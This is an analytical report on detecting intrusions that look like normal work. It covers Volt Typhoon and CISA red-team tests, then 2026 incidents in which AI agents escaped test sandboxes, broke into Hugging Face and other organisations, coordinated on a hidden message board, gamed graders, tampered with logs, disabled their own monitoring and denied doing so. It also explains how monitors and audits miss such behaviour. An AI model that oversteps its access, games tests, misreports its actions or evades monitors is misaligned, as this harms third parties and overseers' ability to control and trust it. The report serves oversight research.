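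The security firm Dragos found that the intruders had been in the utility's systems since February, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. They had moved between machines and taken data, but no sensitive customer information. Dragos said they were after operating procedures and the layout of the electricity grid, which would help someone planning to damage the grid.

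CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* reports that the group got in through a weakness in a firewall and, instead of installing malware, stole login details and posed as a legitimate employee. It also reports that the intruders never gained control of the utility's operations.

The utility had started installing sensors on its operational equipment a month or two before the call. By the time they were in place, the intruders had been inside for seven or eight months. The sensors helped the utility confirm how far the intruders had gone and when, but the first warning came from the FBI.

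By Lawler's account, the utility had some common weaknesses. An outside security provider had not finished installing a firewall update, anyone with an administrator's login could reach the entire network, and the utility did not regularly change the passwords for key systems. Installing the update might have kept the intruders out, and dividing the network would have limited where they could go, whether or not anyone recognized them. The utility later rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help and separated its key parts.

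Littleton therefore looks more like a failure of basic maintenance than proof that the group was undetectable. Calling it neglect would be harsh, though, because Lawler says a small utility doesn't have the staff to build such a network. It is also unclear whether the utility could have seen the evidence that alerted the FBI. Dragos said it couldn't share many details because law enforcement work was continuing.

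### Weaknesses the agencies kept finding

CISA and its partners based their 2024 guide partly on investigations of real intrusions and partly on tests by CISA's red teams, staff who attack an organization with its permission. The red teams often used built-in tools, and CISA and its partners write that defenders rarely detected them. Most of the weaknesses that let the red teams go undetected were ordinary ones.

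Many organizations left logging at its default settings, which often omit the details that would distinguish an intruder's actions from an administrator's. Some suppliers charge extra for more detailed logs, and routers and older systems may not offer them. The agencies advise organizations to log more and to send the logs to a central store where nobody can alter them. Copies would then survive if an intruder deleted the logs on one machine, as Volt Typhoon sometimes did.

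Many organizations also had no baseline of normal activity. Security staff often worked separately from the IT department, so they didn't know what its administrators usually did. In large organizations this separation could stretch an investigation to several months, while the intruder gained more access. The agencies want defenders to keep an up-to-date record of which tools each privileged account uses, at what times and on which machines.

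Organizations also commonly made overly broad exceptions for trusted tools. Red teams often found that ordinary users could run administrative programs they didn't need. Some organizations had exempted one popular remote-control tool too widely because administrators used it every day. Others trusted every internet address belonging to a cloud provider, although attackers can rent those addresses too. The agencies recommend choosing a small set of administrative tools, logging their use in detail, and blocking or raising an alarm on the rest. They also recommend allow-lists, which let only approved programs run.

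Some security teams had more alarms than they could handle. Vulnerability scanners and other automated systems constantly do things that would look suspicious if a person did them. A team that specifies when each automated account should run and which machines it should access can ignore the expected activity and investigate the rest.

CISA (2024) found similar problems at a federal agency that one of its red teams tested. The agency didn't collect, keep or analyze its logs effectively, and bureaucracy and scattered teams hindered its defenders. It also focused on detecting known bad patterns, which made other attack methods harder to detect.

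Following the advice about allow-lists and approved tools improves the detector and also makes honest activity less varied. If Omar can manage servers with only one tool and from only one machine, an intruder has less normal activity to hide in. This increases the total variation distance between honest activity and the intruder's.

Blocking connections also makes failed attempts a useful signal again. The agencies suggest reviewing the connections that firewalls refuse, because in a well-divided network a refusal may come from an intruder exploring it. An intruder exploring a network like Littleton's old one, where an administrator's login gave access to everything, would have met no refusals.

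### What good practice leaves over

Better settings, more staff time and some money can fix most of these weaknesses. But the agencies acknowledge that even organizations that follow best practice have difficulty distinguishing this activity from legitimate work, and that no solution is foolproof.

If an intruder uses Omar's account from Omar's machine, during his shift, to do a job Omar often does, the records will look like Omar's. More detailed logs would help only if some detail differs. Traces in network traffic are also lost unless a sensor captures them at the time.

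A baseline can also include an intruder's activity if the company starts measuring normal activity when the intruder is already inside. Comparing activity with a list of what administrators should be doing avoids this problem, but somebody has to write the list and keep it accurate.

An intruder who logs in only twice a year to check that a password still works leaves very few records, and each may look like any other login. Two-step login checks and regular password changes could end that access even if no one notices the intruder, as long as he can't steal the new password.

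For similar reasons, a search that finds nobody is only partly reassuring. CISA (2025) reported that a hunt for intruders at a critical infrastructure organization found no malicious activity. Its first recommendation was to stop storing passwords in plain text. An intruder who had found such a password could have started with a valid login, the kind of access that is hardest to find in a search.

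### How much defenders could have caught

Some evidence suggests that much of this activity was detectable and the victims weren't looking. Microsoft said that affected organizations would see successful logins from unusual internet addresses. It also said that the group's activity usually included distinctive commands, and it listed alerts in its products that some of these commands could trigger. Together, the two joint advisories and Microsoft's account suggest these opportunities for detection.

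| What the group did | Evidence it could leave | Why defenders could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Broke in through a firewall or similar device | Signs of the attack in crash logs, in one case | Such devices often have limited logging |
| Logged in with stolen accounts | Successful logins from unfamiliar addresses | Honest staff also log in from new places |
| Copied the account database | Records of the program, the new files and the special permissions used | Default logging may omit them, and administrators sometimes make copies too |
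| Came back for newer copies | Another set of the same records | Old logs may be gone |
| Waited | Very little | Few actions to record |

The crash log recorded a failure, so at least one of these intrusions did not look normal at the start. The copied databases are the best evidence for the critical view, because honest staff rarely make such copies and each one exposes every account on the network. If a company had an independent 50% chance of noticing each copy, it would notice at least one of three about 88% of the time. This estimate does not apply to a company that never recorded this kind of activity.

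Hindsight makes the rest of the activity look easier to detect than it was. Microsoft could describe the commands as distinctive because its analysts had already studied several intrusions. According to the 2023 joint advisory, as quoted by OODA Loop, many of the listed signs also appear in legitimate administration. Even the best detector in the SENTINEL test flagged some harmless commands that used the same tools.

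The critical view also depends on what counts as ordinary logging. The agencies don't think default settings are enough, so the view holds only for logging that an organization would have had to switch on and sometimes pay extra for. It is reasonable to expect this of a large power company, but less so of a town utility that depends on an outside provider to update its firewall.

The best support for the critical view is a comparison that CISA published in August 2026. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) explains that CISA's red teams attacked two organizations at the same time, using nearly identical methods. One was a water utility and the other was in the government services sector.

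The utility's security team stopped the first intrusion within minutes, according to eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The testers then switched to an "assumed breach", in which they start with access to the network instead of breaking in. ExecutiveGov reports that the security team also caught some of this later activity.

The government organization did far worse. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that it failed to act on its security alerts. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that it learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it afterwards. Its monitoring had raised alerts, so this wasn't a case of activity too normal to detect.

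Since the methods were so similar, most of the difference probably came from the defenders. But two organizations are a small sample, and the red team eventually took full control of both networks. At the utility it needed a head start, which a real intruder could get by stealing or buying a working login. Even a security team that reacted to a break-in within minutes caught only part of what the testers did once inside.

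## Case reports of AI agents whose actions were noticed late

Unlike CISA's testers, who needed help getting into the water utility's network, an AI agent starts with access because the company that runs it gives it a computer and a valid login. The company also expects it to run code, open files and try another approach when one fails.

At OpenAI in 2026, agents in training and testing typically had a command line, a programming language and a shared login to an internal server that supplied software packages. An outsider would have had to steal this access. James P. Anderson Co. ranked legitimate users who misuse their own access as harder to find than impostors, and an agent that goes beyond its task is more like the legitimate user.

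Some checks that might catch Ruth's intruder don't work on an agent, which has no shift, desk or entry in the building's door log. Each run may involve a new task, so there may be no record of the agent's normal behavior. When many agents share one login, the account name in a log doesn't show which one acted. However, the company can record an agent's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought.

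Misuse is hardest to spot when an agent's job is to hack, because even its permitted work leaves records that would prompt an investigation in most offices. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to find out the most its models could do.

### The alarms at OpenAI

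In July 2026, agents taking this test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A technical report by OpenAI gives the dates of the signals the company had before and after the break-in.

| Date | Signal at OpenAI | What followed |
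|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and internet access that the rules did not allow | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board or its significance |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, which is a check of which network services respond | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the package server failed | Staff rebuilt the server, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
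| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related calls | Staff began stopping the test that day and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after the FBI had been told of the breach.

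The 19 July alert concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not at Hugging Face, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could make the connection only by comparing their findings.

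### Messages that broke nothing

Agents had been leaving files on the package server since at least 20 April. On 12 May, one of them left a note asking for a file that its task required. Others found notes like this and added their own, until the server became an improvised message board. They used the login OpenAI had given them and didn't exploit any weakness, so no system refused anything and nothing crashed.

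These notes are the part of the incident closest to a clean attack. An authorized account was using a server it had permission to use, and about five weeks passed between the first known file and the late-May sighting.

Still, the notes were probably detectable. OpenAI had provided the login so that agents could fetch software, which doesn't require leaving notes. A rule that flagged new files from agents might have caught the first notes with few false alarms. This looks more like the missing rule that SpecterOps describes than like a record nobody could have told from normal work. But an analyst might have dismissed the alarm, because a request for a missing file looks trivial, and the board became dangerous only when agents began using it to share ways around their restrictions.

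### Alarms that people saw

In late May and on 27 June, people noticed what the agents were doing, and the problem was what happened next. By the end of the June investigation, responders knew that agents in the hacking test were using the package server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network, but they still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI gives no reason. A port sweep is roughly what one might expect from a hacking test, so staff may have taken it for a benign trigger, like the alarm about Ruth's new laptop.

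Eight days later, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response either didn't know about the message board or didn't see why it mattered, even though others in the company had that information.

Agents had held administrator-level access to the package server since 26 June, but responders found out only after the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage on 4 July. The outage was a lucky failure signal, because a group of agents that worked less intensively could have kept the same access without causing one.

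Staff took the server offline, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the weakness they had identified. Rebuilding the server erased the message board as a side effect. By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had regained internet access and set up a new board.

OpenAI's timeline contains no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that covers the whole attack on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's chain-of-thought monitors, which scan agents' reasoning and flag worrying passages, did not run on these tests. The reasoning was recorded, and investigators could read it afterwards, but no software was checking it at the time.

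Missing records seem to have mattered less. OpenAI has since added sensors to individual machines and set a common standard for monitoring across its research systems, which suggests there were some gaps. But it reconstructed much of the incident to the minute, so a large part of the evidence had been recorded.

The alarm that worked went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff did not begin stopping the test until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

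OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly on the early signals. The technical report says some of these signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter post uses "should have". "Should have" fits the facts better, at least for 27 June, when staff had already connected the activity to the test and the message board.

Outsiders have not been able to check how OpenAI handled the May, June and 5 July signals, so the public account comes from OpenAI. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The handling of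 the earlier signals fell outside that period.

### What alerted Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signals from harmless ones in its security records. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several such signals revealed the intrusion. The disclosure does not specify the signals or the time.

On a Thursday, the company reported that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents' last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access. The company therefore probably detected the intrusion on Monday, about two days after the agents first took secrets from one of its production servers early on Saturday.

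Hugging Face followed up with a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A summary by the technology firm noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, makes the detection look less successful. Several layers of security produced signals, but their severity wasn't raised as it should have been, and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be right if the signals were connected only near the end of the attack.

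In that case, the weekend at Hugging Face is another example of alarms that nobody acted on. About two thirds of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions happened on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this didn't reliably happen before.

In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's staff describe most of the actions in the attack as failures that led nowhere. If 5,000 failed actions had been visible to the company's sensors, and each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be more than 99%. With that many attempts, it was easy to detect something but hard to recognize that the scattered alarms belonged to one serious intrusion.

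These agents went from running code in one part of a production system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They had finished that stage before Monday, so the response came too late to prevent it, even though two days is far shorter than the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases.

The investigation that followed was faster. Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded much of their traffic.

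### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may well be true, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one described its actions as "arguably unauthorized".

But the claim is about a case whose details OpenAI already knew. For its later reviews of the agents' reasoning, the company improved its monitors specifically to find the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. If the monitors now in use share those improvements, their success on this case is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one. Canale's best detector did far worse on attack types that he wrote after finalizing its rules.

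The claim also comes without a false alarm rate. OpenAI has reviewed millions of agent runs since the incident. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, it would raise 100 false alarms per million runs. A team could handle that many in a month, but probably not in a day.

A warning more than a day ahead would also have come later than the ones OpenAI already had. The late-May sighting came about six weeks before the break-in, the port-sweep alert two weeks before, and the outage alert six days before. All three concerned earlier activity, so acting on them might not have prevented this attack. But another alarm would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently than they did to these.

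OpenAI now also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. After the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a rule like this had covered the 19 July alert, it would probably have stopped the test before the agents read the 956 secrets, which happened two hours and 40 minutes after the alert.

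It is less clear that the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June. The port sweep was real, but staff who considered it normal for a hacking test could have classified the alarm as false and let the agents continue. OpenAI is also defining which behaviors staff must report to more senior people, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and that comes closer to fixing what went wrong in June.

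Other safeguards might have made the alarm unnecessary. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its agents the instructions and software from its commercial coding product, and their tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. These experiments also tested a known problem, but the safeguard reduces the behavior instead of relying on someone to notice it. OpenAI is also isolating high-risk tests more strictly and adding decoys.

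### Longer delays elsewhere

The OpenAI case is unusually well documented because a victim noticed and published its findings. In other cases from 2026, the people affected did not hear about an agent's actions for months.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" and described its direct effects as minor.

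In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

| Event | Who learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave files on OpenAI's package server | A team at OpenAI | 5 weeks |
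| Agents gain administrator-level access to that server | OpenAI's responders | 9 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 2 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI | 9 days |
| An agent breaches the Medicare portal | The Australian government | 3 months |
| A model sends the false tip | Philadelphia police | 2 months |

These delays don't all measure the same thing. The Hugging Face figures are close to dwell time, but the last two delays also include any time between the AI company finding out and telling the people affected. Better monitoring wouldn't shorten that part of the delay.

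The false tip also shows how little the recipient may learn from an action like this. Anyone can fill in a form on a public website, so one more submission isn't unusual. Marking the tip as spam kept it from wasting detectives' time, but didn't show that an AI model had written it or that other sites might have received something similar. The AI company has better evidence in its record of what the model did, but someone has to search that record, as Anthropic has begun to do.

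By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that most of them dated from May or June. This could mean that the restrictions introduced after July worked, or that nobody had yet found the later cases. If discovery often takes two or three months, a count made in October will miss much of what happened in August and September.

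ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. If an agent can change the software that monitors it, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence about what the agent has done. The company then needs a separate record of changes to the monitoring, kept where the agent can't reach it, because it can't rely on the agent's own account.

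### Pursuing a task too far

None of these cases is evidence of planned sabotage, in which an agent sets out to do harm and hides it. In the best-documented case, the agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

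Many agents kept working for days after they had obtained the right answer by cheating, because they had read that the scoring also checked how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this. At Hugging Face, when an agent sent a cloud service a command that could have destroyed something, it asked for a simulation instead of the real action. Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated over attacking an outside company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

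Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the independent investigation, describes agents' efforts, lasting several days, to deceive the scorer into accepting cheated answers, including attempts to tamper with logs. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, and found little sign that agents tried to mislead human reviewers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the independent investigators reached a similar view. The agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into evading people.

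The two monitoring cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

An agent that evades a check to finish its task can be as hard to detect as one that does so to cause harm, but the two can differ in how much else they hide. SANS, a security training organization, points out that nobody had told the model in the Hugging Face attack to be stealthy, so its activity was loud and repetitive. SANS advises companies to rehearse for an attacker who has told a model to stay quiet. Failed actions and an outage were two of the signals that exposed the agents in these cases, and a model told to stay quiet might produce far fewer failed actions and no outage.

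## What searches of AI logs and tests of AI monitors found

An agent that causes no outage and sets off no alarm still leaves a transcript of its commands, their results and often its written reasoning. The company that runs the agent can search its transcripts months later and, because it knows how many it searched, calculate how often a problem turned up. Mandiant's figures can't provide such a rate because they cover only intrusions that somebody had already discovered.

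### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

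Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

The count was too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reports that the July review relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR's outside review. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then searched much more widely.

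| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July review | 141,006 | Three incidents, in six runs |
| Set that the July review missed | Not published | A fourth incident, in one run |
| Wider scan, first stage | About 481 million | 9.2 million passed to the second stage |
| Wider scan, second stage | 9.2 million | The same four incidents, and no others as severe |

The first stage selected 1.9% of the transcripts, or 9.2 million, for further review. At five minutes each, a person would need about 380 working years to read them, so Anthropic used Claude. The seven runs in the four incidents amount to one in 69 million of all the transcripts and one in 1.3 million of those Claude reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless transcripts, people would have had to check about 920 false alarms to find the seven runs.

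The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies are legally required to report an AI incident only once they know about it. Such a law would have allowed the January incident to go unreported for seven months.

### What the wider scan looked for

The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. This was sensible because a model may type much the same commands whether it attacks a pretend company or a real one, but the addresses differ.

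The same filter would miss other kinds of harm. If an agent had quietly weakened safety research on Anthropic's own computers, its transcript might not have contained a public address, and the first stage would then have discarded it. Anthropic's finding that there were no other cases as severe is therefore good evidence about break-ins over the internet but much weaker evidence about other harm.

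It is also hard to estimate how many internet break-ins the scan would miss. It found all four known incidents again, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Its designers also knew about those four, which all came from tests built by the same outside company. A harder check would be to hide invented incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and count how many the scan found.

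The rate also depends on which runs are counted. The September assessment leaves out a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organizations. The rate in the July review was 0.004%.

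The two figures are compatible because AISI had deliberately given one very capable model internet access, while the model may never have got online in a great many of Anthropic's 141,006 runs. A low rate across many transcripts is a poor guide to what a model does when it has the opportunity.

### Which monitors would have caught the known incidents

Anthropic had the records of these incidents but hadn't read them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six bad ones, and a random 10% would have had about a 47% chance. If the sample had included one, the reviewer would still have had to recognize what had happened.

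For its September assessment, Anthropic tested several monitors on the first three incidents. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application after failing to reach its assigned target.

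| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitor | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Filters against hacking by customers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode, which checks a coding agent's actions | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor, shown the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged |
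| Offline monitor, not shown the reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | Not reported | Nothing flagged |

The live monitor looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the monitor reliably catches the behavior in these incidents, but the company built it after the July disclosure, so they are a weak test of it. There were also only three incidents, and a monitor that catches half of such incidents would have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

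The filters against hacking by customers have the opposite problem. They flagged all three runs almost immediately because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would probably flag nearly every legitimate hacking test too, and Anthropic leaves them off during these tests because they flag so much. If they flagged all 141,006 runs in the July review, they would catch every incident, but only one flagged run in 23,500 would involve a real incident. They are far more useful in ordinary customer traffic, where a request to break into a company is already a reason to stop.

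Auto mode did badly on the research model's run. Anthropic suggests this is because the run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. Of the three, this run came closest to a clean attack, at least when judged by auto mode's instructions.

The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning described the internet as a simulation and the monitor accepted that description. The monitor flagged about half the actions when the reasoning was removed.

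Reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor catch harm. In the research model's case, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a flag from either version, though this would produce more false alarms.

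The Mythos 5 transcript contained evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed each result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the same model, the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly classified only 1% that way. Better analysis of records the company already held could therefore have exposed this attack, as in many of the cases CISA's red teams found.

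The comparison doesn't include false alarm rates, so it's unclear how well any of these monitors would separate a real incident from a normal test. If the 1% figure covers the whole run of about 1,880 actions, the monitor flagged about 19 of them. Nineteen flags would stand out if harmless hacking tests produced none, but not if the monitor also flagged 1% of the actions in those tests.

Human reviewers can also mistakenly overrule a monitor. Anthropic used automated monitors to find flawed training exercises, including ones that a model could pass by cheating. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left the flawed exercises in use for longer. Anthropic is now making the rules for dismissing a flag stricter.

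### Counting attempts to cheat

AISI used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its hacking tests, either by going outside a task's scope or by breaking an explicit rule to get the answer. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

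AISI estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had identified by hand. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of these examples and then flagged 200 out of 1,000 new runs. If all the flags were correct, the best estimate would be 250 runs with cheating. This assumes that undiscovered cheating was as easy for the monitor to catch as the known examples. If it was harder to catch, the true number would be higher, but there would be no way to tell from the known examples how much higher.

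AISI also revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. This was worth doing because the number of flags is a safe lower bound on the number of real cases only if few flags are wrong. But such changes can also make a monitor miss more real cases, just as raising the threshold misses more thefts from Ruth's account.

Asking the models was not a reliable substitute, because they didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating.

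Anthropic found that a model's answers also depended on their apparent audience. When staff replayed the Mythos 5 incident and asked the model about its actions, it acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers to questions described as private.

### One harmful act or many small defects

Anthropic found that the models in the four Claude incidents were trying to complete the exercises. It also found that they never tried to hide evidence of their actions, which a saboteur would have a reason to do. None of the incidents was therefore low-signal sabotage, in which a trusted person or AI system deliberately causes harm that looks like ordinary work or error.

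Suppose Ruth's employer uses an AI agent to maintain its claims software. The agent could do harm in one act, such as deleting the company's only backup, or through many small defects, by making slightly more mistakes than it needs to.

Deleting the only backup is a single event, so a monitor has one chance to catch it, and a correct alarm may come too late. But honest agents rarely do this, so the record of it is unusual. A company can also forbid the deletion.

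When a saboteur plants many small defects, each one looks like an honest mistake, and a reviewer who finds one will probably fix it and move on. The evidence of sabotage is the total number of defects. If an honest agent introduces a defect in 5% of its tasks and a saboteur does so in 6%, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would have about a 20% chance of detecting the difference after 1,000 tasks. After 10,000 tasks, the chance would be 98%, but by then the saboteur would have planted about 100 extra defects.

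The test works only if the company knows the honest rate, as with the thief who takes one extra file a day, and that rate could change with a new model or harder tasks.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

A pilot report by Anthropic (2025) rated Claude Opus 4's sabotage risk as very low but not completely negligible. It defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report found strong reassurance against harm that needed long, highly reliable work and concealment, but less against harm from one-off actions.

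Much of the reassurance came from the model's limitations. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it couldn't reliably cover its tracks even when told to. If a model has an independent 10% chance of giving itself away at each step, it has a 90% chance of staying hidden through a single action but only about a 0.5% chance through a 50-step plan.

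This kind of reassurance weakens quickly as models improve. If the chance of giving itself away falls to 1% per step, the same model would stay hidden through all 50 steps about 61% of the time. By 2026, the Claude models in the four incidents were working for 10 to 34 hours per run. That is evidence that they can work for a long time, but not that they can hide what they are doing, since nobody had read the transcripts when the incidents went unnoticed.

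The pilot report also distinguishes spreading harm across safety research, which it calls "diffuse sandbagging", from targeting a particular piece of it. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. A model doesn't need a complicated plan to make slightly worse choices, so its unreliability on long tasks may offer less protection against diffuse sandbagging.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gave the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 the same rating, "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on that model and agreed with the rating, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

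The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 was still undiscovered when METR finished its review in March. This shows why a few weeks without a known incident should add only a little confidence. It doesn't prove the rating wrong, because the break-in happened in a test before release and the rating concerns catastrophes, not every serious incident.

In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still considered the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. It later clarified that staff had tried to defeat only one key component of a monitoring system.

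Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. The company had known about those incidents for only a few weeks, although the earliest one known at the time had occurred in April.

Anthropic also raised its February rating for another risk from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an eleven-month filter gap that the company had not noticed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's February report had left out the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have caused real-world harm, but concluded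 that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic was right to draw that conclusion. A risk rating based on monitoring depends on the monitoring being switched on everywhere that matters, and a gap like this produces no alarm.

### An audit of three trained saboteurs

Anthropic has also tested whether the audits it runs before releasing a model would expose a saboteur. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two harmless ones. They did not train the saboteurs to hide from the audit.

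An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations and wrote a report on each of five models. A human auditor, who didn't know which models were saboteurs, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly, which random guessing would do about 3% of the time. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

On its own, the automated auditor exposed only the most blatant of the three. It had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but this evidence didn't show up in its overall summaries and average scores. If 2,100 conversations average 3 out of 10 for bad behavior, changing ten of them into obvious sabotage that scores 10 raises the average by only about 0.03. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

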